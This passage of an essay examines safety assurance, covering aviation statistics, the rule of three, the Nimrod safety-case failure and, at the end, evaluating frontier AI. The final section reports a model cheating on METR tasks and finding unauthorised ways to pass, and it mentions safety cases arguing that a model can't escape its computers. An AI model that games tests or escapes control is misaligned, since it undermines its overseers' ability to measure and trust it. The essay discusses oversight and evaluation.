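This rule makes testing alone impractical for anything that has to be very safe. Aviation engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing, they would need about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take more than 800 years to fly that many hours. If there were a single failure in that time, they would need about 4.7 billion hours.

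A small record is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. Koenig reported that two other airlines had already made about 600 flights with the redesigned 737 Max when American first flew it. If we knew only that none of those flights had crashed, we could conclude from the rule only that the crash rate was probably below one in 200 flights. No airline could survive a crash rate near that. Passengers who felt reassured by those flights were relying mostly on what they already believed about airliners and on the FAA's review.

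The FAA also accepts a mixture of experience and Early ETOPS methods, which requires only 15,000 engine-hours. Even with no shutdowns, that would give an upper bound of 0.2 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, ten times the standard for 180-minute flights. The rest of the confidence has to come from the design and the tests.

Engineers can get further by combining measurements with an argument. On an eight-hour flight, a twin-engined aircraft that just meets the 180-minute standard has about a 1 in 3,100 chance of an engine shutting down. If the aircraft is then three hours from an airport, the chance that the other engine also fails on the way is about 1 in 17,000. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 52 million, or a little over two in a billion for each hour of flight. Engineers can get this figure without observing billions of hours, because a few hundred thousand are enough to estimate how often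 a single engine fails.

The same calculation explains why the FAA could allow longer diversions without accepting more risk. An aircraft that just meets the 120-minute standard has about a 1 in 12.5 million chance of losing both engines in this way. The 180-minute aircraft is safer, despite spending an extra hour on one engine, because the calculation multiplies by its lower shutdown rate twice and by the longer diversion time only once.

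But the answer holds only if the engines fail independently. Contaminated fuel could stop both, and so could a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. Suppose only one shutdown in a thousand has a cause that also stops the other engine. The chance of losing both is then at least 1 in about 3 million, some 17 times the original estimate. The FAA warns in its guidance that crews have had to shut down engines and divert because somebody serviced the fluids badly. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* stayed silent for a similar reason.

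### Systems that change

The rule of three works for a system that behaves randomly. People can estimate how often a die lands on six even though they can't predict each throw. But the rule requires the chance of failure to stay the same and the trials to resemble the situations the system will face later, and both conditions are doubtful for adaptive systems.

Suppose a fleet flies three million hours a year without a failure, and its developer updates the software every four months. Each version gets a million hours, so testing can show only that its failure rate is below three per million hours. That limit is 3,000 times the one-in-a-billion target. If every aircraft also learns from its own flights, there may soon be as many versions as aircraft, each with a short record.

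Evidence gathered before an update still has some value afterward. Most updates change little, and the FAA's willingness to count experience from a related aircraft shows that a regulator can give partial credit. Deciding how much credit to give is difficult. An engineer who replaces a pump can usually say which parts of the engine it affects, but she may not be able to say which of a learning system's behaviors will change after another month of training.

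*Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies and colleagues, 2016) describes a NASA workshop held in January 2016 for engineers, researchers and officials. A view that came up repeatedly was that testers should check that a system never does what it must *not* do. Nobody can list every good decision an autonomous aircraft might make, but engineers can specify that it must never leave a certain area. They can then put a simpler program around the complex one. The simpler program never learns, and it takes over when the aircraft is about to leave that area. One participant called his version a safety cage.

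The F-16's collision avoidance system works in a similar way, except that the simple program supervises a pilot instead of a complex program. The method is attractive because the regulator can concentrate on the simple program, which engineers can test by ordinary means. It works best when someone can state the danger exactly and the aircraft can measure it. A simple program can stop an aircraft from flying into a mapped hill, but it would be hard to write one that prevents a poor choice of landing site in an emergency. The simple program also depends on its sensors, and if it shares them with the program it supervises, both may be wrong at the same time.

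Lyons and colleagues describe a more ambitious proposal, in which the system checks its own behaviour against its constraints while it operates and so, in a sense, provides evidence for its own safety. This evidence could be useful in situations that nobody tested. But the regulator would have to trust the part that does the checking, so the proposal makes sense only if that part is easier to verify than the rest of the system.

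Several participants in the workshop preferred to license autonomous systems the way governments license drivers. Somebody pointed out that human pilots aren't deterministic either, and that regulators let them fly once they have shown they are proficient. Driving tests work tolerably well in less than an hour, but that is because examiners already know a lot about people. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat, so examiners don't need to test both.

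Examiners know much less about what success on one task implies about the next for a machine than for a person. Danette Allen, who ran an autonomy laboratory at NASA, told the workshop that autonomous systems often broke when they met something similar but not identical to what they had seen. Systems have improved a great deal since 2016, but an examiner would still need evidence that a particular system generalises the way a person does before giving it a test designed for people.

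Regulators can't finish assessing a system before it enters service, whatever method they use. The National Research Council called for continued monitoring of adaptive systems as they change, and for investigating after every incident how well the system perceived its surroundings and what judgement it made.

### Confidence without safety

An assurance case is supposed to give people justified confidence. Critics say it can easily produce unjustified confidence instead, and their best example is a British military aircraft.

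In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had touched a very hot air duct. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case (an assurance case about safety) for the Nimrod, and it should have identified this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete.

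Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but the rule of three limits what we can infer from it about rare disasters. Engineers had also added hot-air equipment and later in-flight refuelling equipment, so part of the record predated the combination that destroyed this aircraft.

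In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to find it. In her view, the safety case method encourages everyone to do this, and the Nimrod team did it badly. She wanted people to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

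By Tate's definition, assurance requires *justified* confidence. The confidence in the Nimrod was unjustified, so the aircraft was never assured. This definition can help investigators after a crash, but it doesn't much help officials, who have to decide beforehand and couldn't tell the Nimrod's safety case from a good one.

It is better to reform safety cases than to abandon them, as Haddon-Cave recommended. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that people would stop assuming the aircraft was safe, and to make them short enough for the people who operate it to read and use. Others can also check a written case, which they can't do with informal confidence. Haddon-Cave could establish what the Nimrod team had overlooked partly because they had written down their reasoning, and a careful reader could have done the same before the accident.

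A convincing safety case is good evidence that a system is safe only if unsafe systems rarely get one. The same is true of a firm's approval of a program. The regulator therefore needs experts who read carefully and can find the flaws in most cases made for unsafe systems, and it needs the power to reject those cases.

Formally independent reviewers can still miss flaws. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it too had failed to do its job properly. Reviewers need access to the system, enough time, and a reason to put finding faults ahead of finishing on schedule. The relatives of the 737 Max victims sought similar access when they demanded Boeing's documents.

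There is little direct evidence on whether assurance cases make systems safer. Industries that adopt them usually tighten their rules in other ways at the same time, and catastrophic accidents are too rare for simple comparisons to show much. The Nimrod crash shows that a safety case can fail badly, but not how often that happens or whether older methods, such as following a checklist of design rules, would have caught the danger from the hot duct.

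### Evidence about frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face most of these problems at once. Their models change every few months, do a very wide range of tasks, and can behave in ways that make a test hard to score.

METR ran into the scoring problem in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate.

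Either choice can be reasonable. Someone who wants to know how much work the model can do without cheating should count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what it might do if it ignored the rules has reason to look at the higher figure. Cheating, which the FAA never had to check for in engines, is also evidence in its own right, because the NASA workshop wanted testers to verify that a system would not do things like find an unauthorised way to pass.

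This makes it hard to copy the ETOPS rules for AI. To grant authority in stages, a regulator would need a measure that people could agree on, and here a scoring decision changed the result by a factor of more than twenty.

OpenAI proposed using safety cases for frontier AI in September 2026. A developer could set out, for example, why it believes a model can't escape from the computers it runs on, and outsiders could then challenge the weakest step in the argument. But the developer would know far more about the model than almost any reviewer, and would usually have a commercial interest in releasing it. The Nimrod's safety case had a milder form of the same imbalance.

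Some AI companies have promised more outside review. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to "self-police".

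An evaluator embedded in the company could see much more than an outsider who tests the finished product, including failures during training that the company might prefer not to discuss. The public would benefit only if the evaluator could report what it found. An auditor who can publish a criticism also has much less power than the FAA, which can ground an aircraft. A company that has agreed to outside scrutiny can still decide for itself whether to release the model.
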